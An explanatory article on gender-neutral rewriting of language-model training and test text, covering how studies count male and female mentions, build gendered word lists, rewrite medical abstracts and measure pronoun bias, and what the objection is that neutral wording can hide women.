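# Gender-neutral rewriting of text corpora, and how its effect on mentions of women and men is measured

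## What gender-neutral rewriting does to a text

Gender-neutral rewriting, or neutralisation, replaces words that mark a person as male or female with words that do not. "He" and "she" become "they", and "chairman" becomes "chairperson". Writers and editors have long made such changes by hand. Since 2021, researchers have had programs that make them automatically, and some now run these programs on the text used to train language models. They hope the models will then learn fewer assumptions about women and men.

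A corpus is a collection of texts gathered for study or for training. Researchers measure its size in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a very large corpus, called its training text. Developers often train a model further on a smaller set of text, which is called fine-tuning. Test text consists of sentences that researchers give a trained model to see how it behaves. CrowS-Pairs, a widely used test, pairs sentences such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men know how to drive" and records which one the model rates as more likely. A program can make either training or test text gender-neutral, but most of the work so far concerns training text.

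### One sentence before and after

*From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, a 2024 study by Bartl and Leavy at University College Dublin, gives an example from Wikipedia that describes someone named Zachary.

| Original | After rewriting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As a fireman, Zachary is always ready to help people, | As a firefighter, Zachary is always ready to help people, | noun |
| but since his parents' relationship was marked by conflict, | but since their parents' relationship was marked by conflict, | pronoun |
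| he is opposed to commitments. | they are opposed to commitments. | pronoun and verb |

The new version keeps the facts about Zachary's work, parents and attitude to commitment. Replacing "he" with "they" meant changing the verb after it from "is" to "are", while the "is" after "Zachary" stayed. The new version is slightly harder to follow, since "they" could also refer to the parents.

Researchers measure the effect of such edits across millions of sentences by counting gendered terms, which are words that by themselves mark a person as male or female, such as "he", "wife" or "policeman". They make a word list for each group and count every occurrence of a listed word in the corpus as one group mention. A text that contains "she" four times and "aunt" once therefore has five female mentions, even if all five refer to the same woman.

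The number of male and female mentions counted in a text depends on the list of terms used. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) uses 142 pairs of male and female terms. With this list, the original sentence about Zachary has two male mentions, "his" and "he", and the rewritten one has none. Replacing "fireman" does not change the count because the word is not on the list. "Zachary" is not counted either, because the team left out personal names, some of which are ambiguous. Most readers of the rewritten sentence will still picture a man. A fall in group mentions means only that fewer of the listed terms appear, and the text can still identify people as male or female in other ways.

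### Removing, swapping, and adding or dropping texts

An editor can neutralise a gendered term or swap its gender. Görge and colleagues use the sentence "He is a software developer" as an illustration. Neutralising changes it to "They are a software developer", which removes one male mention from the corpus. Gender swapping, which papers usually call counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), changes it to "She is a software developer", which replaces the male mention with a female one. An editor can also leave the wording alone and change which texts are in the corpus, by dropping some that mention men or adding more that mention women.

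Researchers often combine these operations. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) combined swapping and adding by appending a gender-flipped copy of every sentence with a gendered term. This enlarged their corpus by about 59% and balanced its male and female terms. Görge and colleagues preferred to replace the original sentences with the swapped ones, to avoid the side effects of a much larger training set.

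The vocabulary of the field does not keep the operations apart very well. *GeNRe* (2025), which presents a rewriting system for French, defines "gender rewriting" broadly enough to cover both neutralising a sentence and switching it to another gender. The two have quite different effects on the counts. Suppose that a corpus has 700 male and 300 female mentions:

| What the editor does | Male mentions | Female mentions | Male share |
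|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Neutralises half of each group's mentions | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| Neutralises 60% of male and 20% of female mentions | 280 | 240 | 54% |
| Swaps 200 male mentions for female ones | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Keeps everything and adds a fully swapped copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Drops texts with 400 male mentions and no female ones | 300 | 300 | 50% |

Gender-neutral rewriting removes mentions of men and women and adds none. In the second row of the table, the gap between the groups has shrunk from 400 mentions to 200, but men still account for 70% of the mentions that remain. The shares change only if the rewriter removes a larger fraction of one group's mentions than of the other's, as in the third row. To make the counts equal, it would have to remove exactly 400 more male mentions than female ones, and nothing in an instruction to replace "he"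 and "she" with "they" would lead it to do that. A rewriter that replaced every gendered term would bring both counts to zero, making them equal only because the corpus no longer mentioned either group in the listed words.

Some substitutions that pass for neutral replace female terms with terms that may be counted as male. In *NeuTral Rewriter*, Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) offer an option that changes "actress" to "actor" and "heroine" to "hero" because they consider the feminine forms unnecessary. The word list of Görge and colleagues includes "actor" and "hero" as male terms, so under that list each change removes a female mention and adds a male one.

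### Unequal counts and stereotyped associations

People may call a corpus gender-biased for either of two reasons. One is representation imbalance, which some papers call representation bias, where the corpus mentions women and men at unequal rates. The other is stereotyped association, where one group's terms tend to occur with particular traits or jobs, regardless of how often the corpus mentions that group overall.

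Several studies have found more masculine than feminine words in English text. Trhlik and colleagues measured the imbalance in the BabyLM corpus, a training set of about 100 million words that includes children's books, subtitles and speech addressed to children. Male terms made up 2.07% of the corpus and female terms 1.03%. In their reconstruction of the larger corpus used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, the figures were 1.83% and 1.30%. In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) searched 100 million Wikipedia sentences and found 15 million with pronouns of only one gender, around 70% of them masculine. Job titles can be more lopsided. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) counted 44,004 uses of "spokesman" against 14,044 of "spokeswoman", and 4,551 of "congressman" against 419 of "congresswoman", in a 200-million-token sample of web text.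 These studies counted different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

A corpus can have unequal numbers of male and female mentions without stereotyped associations, or the reverse. If a corpus has 500 mentions of each gender but every nurse is "she" and every engineer is "he", its counts are equal and its associations are completely stereotyped. Another corpus might mention men nine times as often as women but link the same share of each group's mentions to each occupation, so that it is unbalanced but free of occupational stereotypes.

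A single neutralising edit affects both faults at once. When "She is a nurse" becomes "They are a nurse", the corpus loses one female mention and one link between women and nursing. Across a whole corpus, though, the two effects can differ in size. If a rewriter removed half of all male and half of all female mentions, the corpus would contain far fewer sentences linking women to nursing, but the male share of gendered mentions would not change. Evidence about one fault is therefore not evidence about the other. Bartl and Leavy, in the study with the Zachary example, tested associations but not whether neutralising made mentions of women and men more equal. They trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, and found weaker links between gendered words and stereotyped fields after neutralising.

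### From style guides to training corpora

The practice is much older than language models. Feminist linguists have campaigned since the 1970s against using masculine words for people in general, and style guides gradually adopted their advice. The American Psychological Association now endorses singular "they", and the European Parliament has issued guidelines on gender-neutral wording. Bartl and Leavy list three aims of gender-inclusive language: to avoid using masculine terms such as "mankind" for everybody, to drop distinctions that do not matter (a headmaster and a headmistress are both head teachers), and to include people who are neither men nor women. They do not list equal numbers of male and female words as an aim, which partly explains why a method built on these aims does not produce equal numbers.

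Two teams separately introduced automatic gender-neutral rewriters for English in 2021. Sun and colleagues intended theirs for users, such as people who want a translation or writing tool to respect their pronouns. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggested that their program could also clean up training data, but left that for future work. Bartl and Leavy took up the idea in 2024, neutralising a corpus of web text, news and Wikipedia and fine-tuning three language models on part of it. In December 2025, Görge and colleagues published the first comparison of male and female mentions in that corpus before and after neutralising. Their imbalance score, on which zero means equal shares, fell from 0.216 to 0.145, and male terms remained in the majority. This is the most direct measurement of how neutralising changes the counts, though they made it mainly to check that the score responds to a known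 change in a corpus.

### The Small Heap and its neutral version

The corpus in that comparison is the Small Heap, the middle one of three related corpora built by Bartl and Leavy. They modelled its mixture of texts on the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and on the Pile, a public corpus of 825 gigabytes. They named theirs the Heap because it was smaller, at about 1.5 gigabytes. They left out computer code and scientific papers because they wanted general-purpose English.

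| Source | Heap | Small Heap | Tiny Heap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 125 million tokens | 25 million | 162,000 |
| CC-News (news articles) | 75 million | 15 million | 240,000 |
| English Wikipedia | 50 million | 10 million | 112,000 |
| Total | 250 million | 50 million | 514,000 |

The Small Heap is a smaller version of the Heap with the same proportions. Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned their models on the Tiny Heap, which contains only the lines of the Small Heap in which they had replaced a gendered noun. Those lines make up about 1% of the Small Heap, so nouns like "policeman" are fairly rare in ordinary text. They also seem to be more common in news than in other text, since news makes up 30% of the Small Heap and 47% of the Tiny Heap.

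Bartl and Leavy created Small Heap Neutral by rewriting the Small Heap in two passes. They first replaced gendered nouns, except those in names, and then ran a rewriter that changed "he", "she" and their other forms to singular "they". For example, "He told newsmen at the scene" became "He told reporters at the scene" and then "They told reporters at the scene". Because both versions come from the same source texts, a difference between their counts reflects the rewriting and not a change of subject matter.

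The name "Small Heap" refers to two different corpora. In the embedding study, Bartl and Leavy use it for the parent corpus of about 250 million tokens, which their fine-tuning paper calls the Heap. Görge and colleagues follow the fine-tuning paper and use it for the corpus of 50 million tokens. The rewriting for the embedding study covered 91 gendered nouns, while for the fine-tuning paper Bartl and Leavy added their own catalogue of 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms. The weaker associations in the embedding study therefore come from a corpus five times the size of the one behind the fall from 0.216 to 0.145, and from a rewrite that used a much shorter list of nouns.

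## Deciding which texts and which mentions to neutralise

Researchers have to decide which texts to rewrite and which mentions to change. They can rewrite a model's training text, its test text, or both. Within a text, they can rewrite every gendered term or only some, such as those that don't refer to anyone in particular.

### Training text, test text or both

Rewriting training text changes what a model learns. If a corpus keeps pairing "physician" with "he", a model trained on it will tend to do the same, and replacing the pronouns before training removes the pattern. Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, edited medical training text for this reason instead of correcting a model's output afterwards. Rewriting a large corpus and then training a model on it is expensive, and outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model because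 they have no access to its training text. Rewriting can also remove information that a model needs, such as a patient's sex.

Rewriting test text leaves the model unchanged and shows how it behaves when a sentence gives no gender. This takes little compute and works on any model that outsiders can query. But neutralising a test sentence can make it useless. If both sentences in the CrowS-Pairs example about driving had "people" as their subject, comparing them would not show how the model treats women and men. A neutral test sentence therefore needs a gap where the model can supply a gender, such as a missing pronoun.

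Testers can also keep gendered versions of a prompt alongside the neutral one. For *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, Schmidt and Hess (2026) wrote German prompts for 50 situations, each in a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version. Their English example asks a model to describe the daily tasks of an actor, an actress or a performer. The neutral version shows which forms the model uses when the prompt specifies no gender, while the other two show whether it keeps to the gender given.

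Rewriting both the training text and the test text makes the results harder to interpret. A model trained on text with "they" in place of "he" will probably fill the gaps in similar test sentences with "they". It has then learned the new wording, but it may still treat women and men differently. To check this, researchers need test sentences that mention women and men, so they have to leave at least some of the test text gendered.

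### What a neutral test sentence can show

A neutral test sentence shows which gender a model assigns when the sentence specifies none, but not where that preference comes from, whether it would persist in a longer text, or how the model treats someone whose gender is specified.

In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) built a test from sentences in which only the pronoun points to a gender, pairing "We appreciate that he's here" with "We appreciate that she's here", for example. Both versions are equally natural, so a model without a preference should rate them about equally likely.

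To find words without gender associations, they used the Pile, the public corpus on which Bartl and Leavy partly modelled the Heap. They counted how often each word appeared close to "he" and to "she", within a window of ten words, and gave the word a score:

score(word) = PMI(word, "she") − PMI(word, "he")

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. A word with a positive score leans towards "she", and one with a negative score towards "he". Belem and colleagues sampled 500 words with scores between −0.263 and 0.263, a range that includes "time", "good" and "work". They had ChatGPT write sentences combining each word with a pronoun, in three sets with maximum sentence lengths of 5, 10 and 20 words. They made an opposite-gender version of each sentence, discarded unnatural pairs, and removed pairs containing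 any word whose score was too far from zero.

They applied the same filter to two older sets of test sentences about people in various jobs, WinoBias and Winogender. (WinoBias also exists in a gender-neutral version, WinoBias+, which researchers use to check rewriting programs.) The filter removed far more of the older sentences, because their designers had chosen jobs with strong gender stereotypes:

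| Test set | Sentence pairs before filtering | Pairs left under the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences of up to five words | 4,404 | 3,701 |
| WinoBias | 1,586 | 409 |
| Winogender | 240 | 107 |

Belem and colleagues counted a model as fair on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models they tested, which included Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo, were fair on only 9% to 41% of the stereotype-free sentences. For example, 22 of the 28 preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the female version. Tightening the filter barely helped, changing the models' scores by at most 1.33 percentage points on the shortest new sentences. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

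Which pronoun the models preferred depended on the sentences. On the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sets, every model favoured "he" by more than 40 percentage points. On the new sentences, some models leaned strongly towards "she" and others towards "he". Belem's summary for AIhub, under the same title (2024), reports, for example, that most models preferred the male version of "The flight cancellation affected [pronoun]" and the female version of "[pronoun] plans adventurous vacations every year".

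Belem and colleagues concluded that gender-related words in a sentence are not the only source of bias. But part of the male preference may reflect representation imbalance, a surplus of "he" over "she" in the training text. Their score corrects for how common the two words are overall, so in a corpus with twice as many uses of "he" as of "she", a word with a score of zero still appears near "he" twice as often. A model that reproduced those frequencies would give the male version of a sentence about twice the probability and fail the test, without having learned any stereotyped association. However, a surplus of "he" cannot explain why several models trained on the Pile preferred "she" on the new sentences.

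The test also left out "they", because ChatGPT wrote ungrammatical sentences with it. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) included "they" in a study of six openly available models. The study described people by physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "he", "she" and "they". It then reworded the prompts, for example by replacing "word" with "gendered pronoun" in a prompt that began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear". On a scale from 0 (the shares of the three pronouns stayed the same) to 1 (they changed completely), most models averaged about 0.5.

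When a prompt mentioned gender or contained test-like instructions, the models gave more weight to "they" and less to "he". Gao and Kreiss also made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, which shifted the scores and in some cases reversed the direction of the bias. A model may therefore look more neutral when a prompt resembles a gender-bias test than in ordinary use.

Even an irrelevant sentence can change which pronoun a model chooses. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave five models 360 sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." They then added a sentence before the original one, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" will be ready in the morning. "Her" refers to the customer and gives no clue to the mechanic's gender, yet the models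 became more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic.

Without the extra sentence, the choices of four of the five models matched people's stereotypes about the roles to some degree. Adding the sentence weakened the match and in most cases removed it. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the models were just repeating the preceding pronoun. Repetition could not account for the effect in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. A score from isolated neutral sentences is therefore a poor guide to the pronouns a model will choose in a longer text.

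### Which mentions to rewrite

Once researchers have chosen a text, they can rewrite all gendered terms, only generic ones, or only those tied to occupations. A generic term, such as "mankind" or the "his" in "a driver must carry his licence", refers to people in general or to anyone who fits a description.

| What to rewrite | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gendered terms | "Zachary… he is opposed" becomes "they are opposed" | The program need not work out who is meant | Hides the gender of known people |
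| Generic terms only | "A driver must carry his licence" becomes "their licence" | Removes no facts about individuals | The program must tell generic from specific uses |
| Terms tied to occupations | "The surgeon… his time" becomes "their time" | Targets stereotypes about jobs | Leaves most gendered terms in place |

Bartl and Leavy's second pass over the Small Heap took the first approach to pronouns, changing "he" and "she" whoever they referred to. This approach has the largest effect on the counts because it can change every gendered pronoun. It removes "he" from a rule about drivers, but also "she" from a biography of a woman.

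Generic terms are the easiest to justify rewriting. A rule about drivers applies to women too, so "his licence" is misleading and "their licence" is more accurate. *GeNRe* cites psychological research in which masculine words for people in general led readers to think of men, and Schmidt and Hess cite similar findings for German. Rewriting these terms should also narrow the gap between male and female mentions. Writers have traditionally used "he" and "man" for everyone, and rarely "she" and "woman", so most changes would remove a male mention and no female ones. How far the gap narrows depends on how many of a corpus's male mentions are generic, and text about particular men may contain few.

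Rewriting terms tied to occupations affects some generic uses, such as "any physician… he", but also mentions of particular people whom the text identifies only by their job. It requires a program that can determine whom each pronoun refers to.

### Rewriting only job-linked pronouns in medical abstracts

Schaefer and Roberts built such a program for PubMed, a database of medical research. They wanted to weaken the link between medical jobs and men without removing information about patients. A patient's sex can matter to a diagnosis, as with prostate or ovarian cancer, so the program had to leave pronouns for patients and trial participants unchanged.

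It worked in three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405b, a language model from Meta, read an abstract with one pronoun marked and named the person or thing it referred to.
2. The same model sorted that answer into one of six categories: patient, occupation, named individual, author of the abstract, animal or other.
3. If the category was occupation, the program replaced the pronoun with the matching form of "they". It also turned "he or she" into "they".

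One 1968 abstract mentions "the unwillingness of the surgeon to spend most of his time performing abortions". The program changed "his" to "their" because the text does not name the surgeon. It left "his" alone in a 1980 abstract about lectures by "Dr. Mora and his staff".

Schaefer and Roberts checked the program against samples of pronouns that two people had labelled by hand. It identified what the pronoun referred to in 98.8% of 500 cases. In a separate check of 250 cases, it found 97% of the references to occupations, and 99% of the references it labelled as occupations were correct. However, about 30% of the references it labelled as patients belonged in another category. In this design, that is the safer error because it leaves a pronoun unchanged when the program could have neutralised it.

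The hand-labelled pronouns also show that the rule is narrow. Of 500 gendered pronouns, 323 referred to patients or trial participants, 115 to named individuals and only 24 to occupations. When Schaefer and Roberts ran the program on 379,000 abstracts from 1965 to 1980, it changed only 1,400 (about 0.4%). So few changes would hardly alter the overall numbers of male and female mentions.

However, it had a large effect on the model's choice of pronouns. Schaefer and Roberts trained two versions of BERT, one on the original abstracts and one on the set with the 1,400 rewritten ones. They tested both on 50 sentences from abstracts published after 1980, ten for each of five jobs. They hid a gendered pronoun in each sentence and had the model fill the gap with a form of "he", "she" or "they". They ran the same test on BERT before any medical training and on PubMedBERT, a model trained on PubMed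 text without neutralisation.

| Model | Sentences in which it chose "they", "them" or "their" |
|---|---|
| BERT before medical training | 40% |
| PubMedBERT | 20% |
| BERT trained on the original 1965–1980 abstracts | 4% |
| BERT trained on the partly rewritten abstracts | 70% |

This figure, which Schaefer and Roberts call the inclusive replacement rate, measures how often a model chooses "they" where the original author wrote a gendered pronoun. With 50 sentences, 4% is two sentences and 70% is 35. The rate does not measure how the model divides the remaining sentences between "he" and "she", or whether it gives better medical answers. The test also closely resembles the edit, because the program replaced "he" with "they" after words like "surgeon" and the test measured whether the model did the same. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned the new pattern, but much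 weaker evidence that it lost a bias against women.

The drop from 40% to 4% after training on the original abstracts shows how strongly older text can pull a model towards gendered pronouns. Changing only 1,400 abstracts was enough to reverse this, probably because pronouns for occupations were rare in the corpus. Those abstracts contained nearly all the examples from which the model could learn which pronoun to use after "physician" or "surgeon".

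The results varied by job:

| Job | Neutral pronoun chosen | Occurrences in the rewritten abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 100% | 298 |
| Surgeon | 100% | 135 |
| Doctor | 70% | 89 |
| Practitioner | 60% | 68 |
| Nurse | 30% | 64 |

Schaefer and Roberts attribute the differences to frequency, since the model had seen more neutral examples for physicians than for nurses. But the model chose a neutral pronoun twice as often for practitioners as for nurses, although "practitioner" and "nurse" were almost equally frequent. The strong association between nurses and women may also have contributed. The test had only ten sentences per job, and the results for practitioners and nurses differed by three sentences, so it cannot establish the cause.

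### The objection that neutral words hide women

The strongest objection to neutralising is that it makes women less visible. If a rewriter changes "she" to "they" throughout an article about an engineer, readers and models can no longer learn from the article that a woman did the work. Even if the male and female shares of mentions stay the same, fewer mentions of women remain.

Sometimes gender is the point of the text. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses a tagging system that labels an image of women suffragists marching "people", "walking" and "street". The labels are accurate, but they leave out why the women were marching, so someone searching an archive for the history of women's suffrage may not find the image. A rewriter that turned "women demanded the vote" into "people demanded the vote" would similarly leave out that the sentence is about women's suffrage.

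Neutral words may also leave a male default in place. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) examined neutral and gendered terms for people in two collections of fiction. The neutral terms took on a masculine gender about twice as often as a feminine one, at 14.9% against 7.5% in one collection and 11.4% against 5.1% in the other.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, found a much larger difference in stories written by language models. They had six models continue a story about a talking animal from an opening such as "and then the pig said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving," and collected 23,800 stories, varying the animal, the place and the randomness of the models' output. They then used a program to identify which pronouns referred to the animal. Compared with their own labels for 200 stories, the program's results scored 0.95 out of 1 on average.

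Of all the stories, 40.6% had a male animal, 2.2% a female one and 57.2% a neutral one. The neutral group combines stories that used "it" for the animal (38.2% of all stories) with those that repeated a phrase like "the pig" instead of using a pronoun (19%). Only two stories used "they" for a single animal. Among animals with a gender, 95% were male.

Finkley and colleagues compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed almost the same story in a survey by The Pudding, a data journalism outlet. The people had received only the version set at a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories:

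| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river stories | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Six models, river stories | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Six models, all stories | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |
| OLMo3, all stories | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1, all stories | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% |

In the river stories, the models wrote about a fifth fewer male animals than people did, and almost four-fifths fewer female ones. The extra neutral stories therefore mostly displaced female characters. Finkley and colleagues argue that models that favour neutrality may erase the groups that neutrality is meant to protect. In a University of Washington news article (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. Walsh presents this as a hypothesis, since outsiders cannot see how the companies trained their models.

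Results for individual models do not show that more neutrality leads to fewer female characters. OLMo3 wrote the most neutral stories and had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 wrote the fewest neutral stories and had one of the lowest shares of female animals. The study also covers new stories about animals, most of them called "it", rather than existing text about people that an editor has changed from "she" to "they". It does show that a large share of neutral characters, here 57%, can occur with almost no female ones, which a researcher who reported only the neutral share would miss.

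### How readers understand "they"

Changing "he" or "she" to "they" can also change the meaning, because "they" may refer to several people, as in the sentence about Zachary and his parents. *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure* (2026) gives a similar example: "Will gave some water to Alex. Then they put down the batons." Either Alex or both of them may have put down the batons. The researchers told participants beforehand that Alex uses "they", then tested whether hearing more examples of the singular use made them more likely to choose the singular reading. According to the title, people do adapt. A rewritten corpus also contains many examples of singular "they", but it doesn't tell a reader or a model beforehand who uses the pronoun, and it includes plural uses too.

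"They" may also suggest that the person is non-binary. *Beyond She and He* (2025), a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, notes that English speakers have used singular "they" for centuries, either for people in general or to conceal someone's gender, and more recently for particular non-binary people. It describes an experiment in which participants read about scholarship applicants called "they" and picked a photograph of the person they thought they had read about. Their choices were spread about evenly over people who looked feminine, masculine or neither. Readers thus mostly took "they" as leaving the gender open. This weakens the worry that readers will assume the person is non-binary, but it supports the objection about visibility, because many readers of a neutralised text about a woman would not picture a woman.

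Findings are mixed on whether "they" sounds natural for someone whose gender is known. *What do they mean?* (2024), a systematic review, includes one study in which participants found "they" as acceptable as "he" or "she", whether or not they knew the person's gender. Other studies in the review found the pronoun less acceptable in some situations or to some speakers.

### Sparing people whose gender is known

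Selective rewriting partly answers the objection about visibility. Under the rule Schaefer and Roberts used, a named woman keeps her pronouns, and so does a female patient. The women a corpus identifies most clearly therefore remain in it, and the rewriter changes only passages about people identified by their jobs.

However, a name is an imperfect guide to whether a text is about a known woman. Schaefer and Roberts point to an abstract that discusses the relationship between "a female surgeon and her partner". The sentence is about the difficulties of women in surgery, so changing "her" to "their" would weaken it. Their rule would not clearly protect it, because the sentence gives the surgeon's occupation but not her name. They suggest further human checks and more detailed grammatical analysis for such cases.

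A better rule might be to neutralise only where the text leaves a person's gender open. *ProText* (2026), a test of whether models assign people the wrong gender in longer texts, treats neutral wording as appropriate in such cases. In one example, a model retells "My partner (Parker) wants to go skydiving" as a story about "an individual" and "their partner, Parker". The original stated neither person's gender, so the neutral wording removes no information. Applied to a corpus, this rule would change "any physician… he" but leave "a female surgeon and her partner" alone. It would also keep "she" for anyone the text has already identified as a woman.

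The more people a rule leaves gendered, the less it changes the counts of women and men. In the sample of 500 medical pronouns, 438 referred to patients or named individuals. If most of the people a rule leaves gendered are men, a rewriter that follows it perfectly will still leave a male majority. Researchers who want women to appear more often need to add mentions of them. *GeNRe* similarly distinguishes French writing techniques that make women visible from those that neutralise gender. Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers spread characters more equally across genders instead of relying on neutral words.

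### When a language model chooses what to change

A language model used to rewrite a corpus may be selective in ways researchers did not ask for. *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions* (Watson, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how four models, including GPT-4o, revise nouns for people's roles. The researchers used 50 sets of nouns, each with a neutral, a feminine and a masculine form, such as "firefighter", "firewoman" and "fireman". They placed these in 527 sentences from personal web pages and asked the models to improve the sentences, without telling them to make the wording neutral.

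Each request also contained a hint about the page's writer. Some hints used a pronoun ("My friend is writing her 'About Me' page"), while others stated the friend's pronouns or gender. With three forms of each noun and nine kinds of hint, there were 14,229 requests.

The models replaced gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, usually with a neutral noun or another neutral phrase. They were more likely to replace a gendered noun if the hint pointed to a non-binary person, and the new wording was then nearly always neutral. For women and men, they were more likely to replace a noun that did not match the person's gender, sometimes with the matching gendered form. Watson and colleagues conclude that the models treated neutral nouns as required for non-binary people and optional for everyone else.

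This pattern partly protects the visibility of women, because a model may keep "congresswoman" for a woman. It also respects people who want others to acknowledge their gender. Watson and colleagues warn against "degendering", in which speakers use neutral words to avoid recognising a transgender person as a woman or a man. Feminist language reformers, by contrast, have recommended neutral role nouns for everyone, so the two aims can require different edits to the same sentence.

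The models also applied their pattern inconsistently. In one example, when revising the same sentence about the same friend, a model kept "fireman" if the request only used the friend's pronouns but changed it to "firefighter" if the request explicitly stated them. Its choice depended on how prominent the request made gender. A corpus rarely states people's pronouns explicitly, so a model revising it might leave many gendered nouns unchanged.

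All four models were also more likely to replace a feminine noun when the rest of the sentence was stereotypically masculine, but none was more likely to replace a masculine noun when the rest was stereotypically feminine. A model that rewrote a corpus this way would tend to remove feminine nouns from the sentences where they contradict a stereotype. Researchers can guard against this by stating which mentions the model should change, then separately counting the male and female mentions it removed from different kinds of text.

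## Choosing the words that count as mentions of women and men

To count how often a text mentions women and men, researchers must first decide which words count as mentions. English has hundreds of candidates, from "she" and "husband" to "cowboy" and "abbess". Some have other meanings, some are rare, and some, such as "nurse", only suggest a gender. The choice affects both the measured imbalance and the measured effect of rewriting, as with "fireman" in the sentence about Zachary.

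Görge and colleagues made a new word list because they found faults in the existing ones. Many were short, some treated "nurse" as a female term, and a widely used list that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018 included words for animals, such as "cow" and "bull".

### Building the list

Görge and colleagues had a language model propose words and a person check them, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a definition, a set of rules and some examples, and had it generate 300 words for each gender. They did this 15 times, because the model gives different words each time. Without duplicates, the answers came to 1,154 female and 1,358 male terms.
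2. They used further prompts to add missing counterparts, such as "groom" for "bride", and missing plurals.
3. They counted how often each term occurred in the Small Heap and dropped those that never did.
4. They took the 300 pairs with the most frequent male terms and the 300 pairs with the most frequent female terms. Most pairs were in both selections, so this left 324.
5. One member of the team checked the 324 pairs against six criteria and kept 142.

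| A word on the list should be | Example of a word that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A label for a group of people or a member of it | "cow" | It refers to an animal |
| Correctly spelled | "bussinesswoman" | It is a misspelling |
| Unambiguous | "manager" | It can refer to a woman or a man |
| Free of associations | "nurse" | It names a job that people associate with women |
| Simple | "male developer" | A program would count the phrase and then "male" again |
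| Not a personal name | "Jordan" | Women and men both have this name |

More than half of the 324 pairs failed, even though the model's instructions had included most of these rules. For example, the checker rejected "manager" as ambiguous and "manageress" as archaic. Görge and colleagues concluded that a model-generated list needs a human check.

They applied the same check to the older list by Zhao and colleagues, which left 171 of its 222 pairs. The two checked lists share 96 female and 95 male terms, a little over half of those left in the older list. Terms found only in the older list, such as "marchioness" and "sororal", are less frequent in the Small Heap than those found only in the new one.

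A second checker might have made different decisions. After the check, the older list still contains the misspelling "adultress" and pairs "governor" with "governess", although a governess is a woman who teaches children in their home and a governor can be any gender.

Görge and colleagues made lists of gender and religious terms by the same method, but ranking the terms by frequency worked better for gender. For Christianity, vague words such as "community" ranked highest, above clear ones such as "protestant", so the researchers kept the religious terms in the order the model had produced them.

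### How long the list needs to be

To see whether 142 pairs were enough, Görge and colleagues calculated their imbalance score for the Small Heap with only the most frequent term for each gender, then with the two most frequent, and so on. Once the list had 30 terms per gender, adding another changed the score by less than 0.00001. Even if each of the remaining 112 terms had changed the score by that much in the same direction, the total change would have been about 0.001, compared with a score of 0.216.

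The score settles so quickly because a few very frequent words, such as "he" and "she", dominate the counts. Words like "abbot" and "abbess" are so rare that including them makes almost no difference to the score.

Lists of unequal length had little effect on the score for the same reason. The age lists had 83 terms for young people, 81 for old people and only 19 for middle-aged people. Cutting each list to its 19 most frequent terms changed the score by 0.0083, and young people were still mentioned most often and middle-aged people least often.

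A short list is therefore enough for the score. But Görge and colleagues also used their list to select sentences to check for stereotypes, and a list of 30 common words would miss a sentence whose only gendered term is "abbess".

The test shows that leaving out rare words does little harm, but not that the frequent words belong on the list. If a program counts a common word as a mention when it is used in another sense, the error enters the score early, and adding more terms does not remove it.

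### Errors in the published list

Görge and colleagues published all 142 pairs, with the male term first. Several entries do not meet their own criteria:

| Entry | Problem | Likely effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| "prior" and "prioress" | "Prior" usually means "earlier", as in "prior to the meeting" | Adds false male mentions |
| "god" and "goddess" | "God" usually refers to a deity, not to a man | Adds false male mentions |
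| "don" and "doña" | "Don" is also a verb and a first name, and some programs split "don't" into "don" and "t" | Adds false male mentions |
| "bride" and "groom" | The pair is in reversed order | Adds "bride" to the male terms and "groom" to the female ones |
| "his" and "her", "him" and "her" | "Her" appears twice | None if the program counts each "her" once |
| "masculinity" and "femininity" | They refer to qualities, not to people | Adds mentions of nobody in particular |

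The list also contains "groom" and "bride" in the correct order, so a program that took male terms from the left and female terms from the right would count every "bride" once as a male mention and once as a female one. This would make the two groups look slightly more equal than they are.

"Her" is listed twice because it corresponds to "his" in "her car" but to "him" in "I saw her". Görge and colleagues checked each word of a sentence against the list for each gender, which suggests that they counted each "her" once. The difference between the two uses matters more in gender swapping, where a program has to replace "her" with either "his" or "him".

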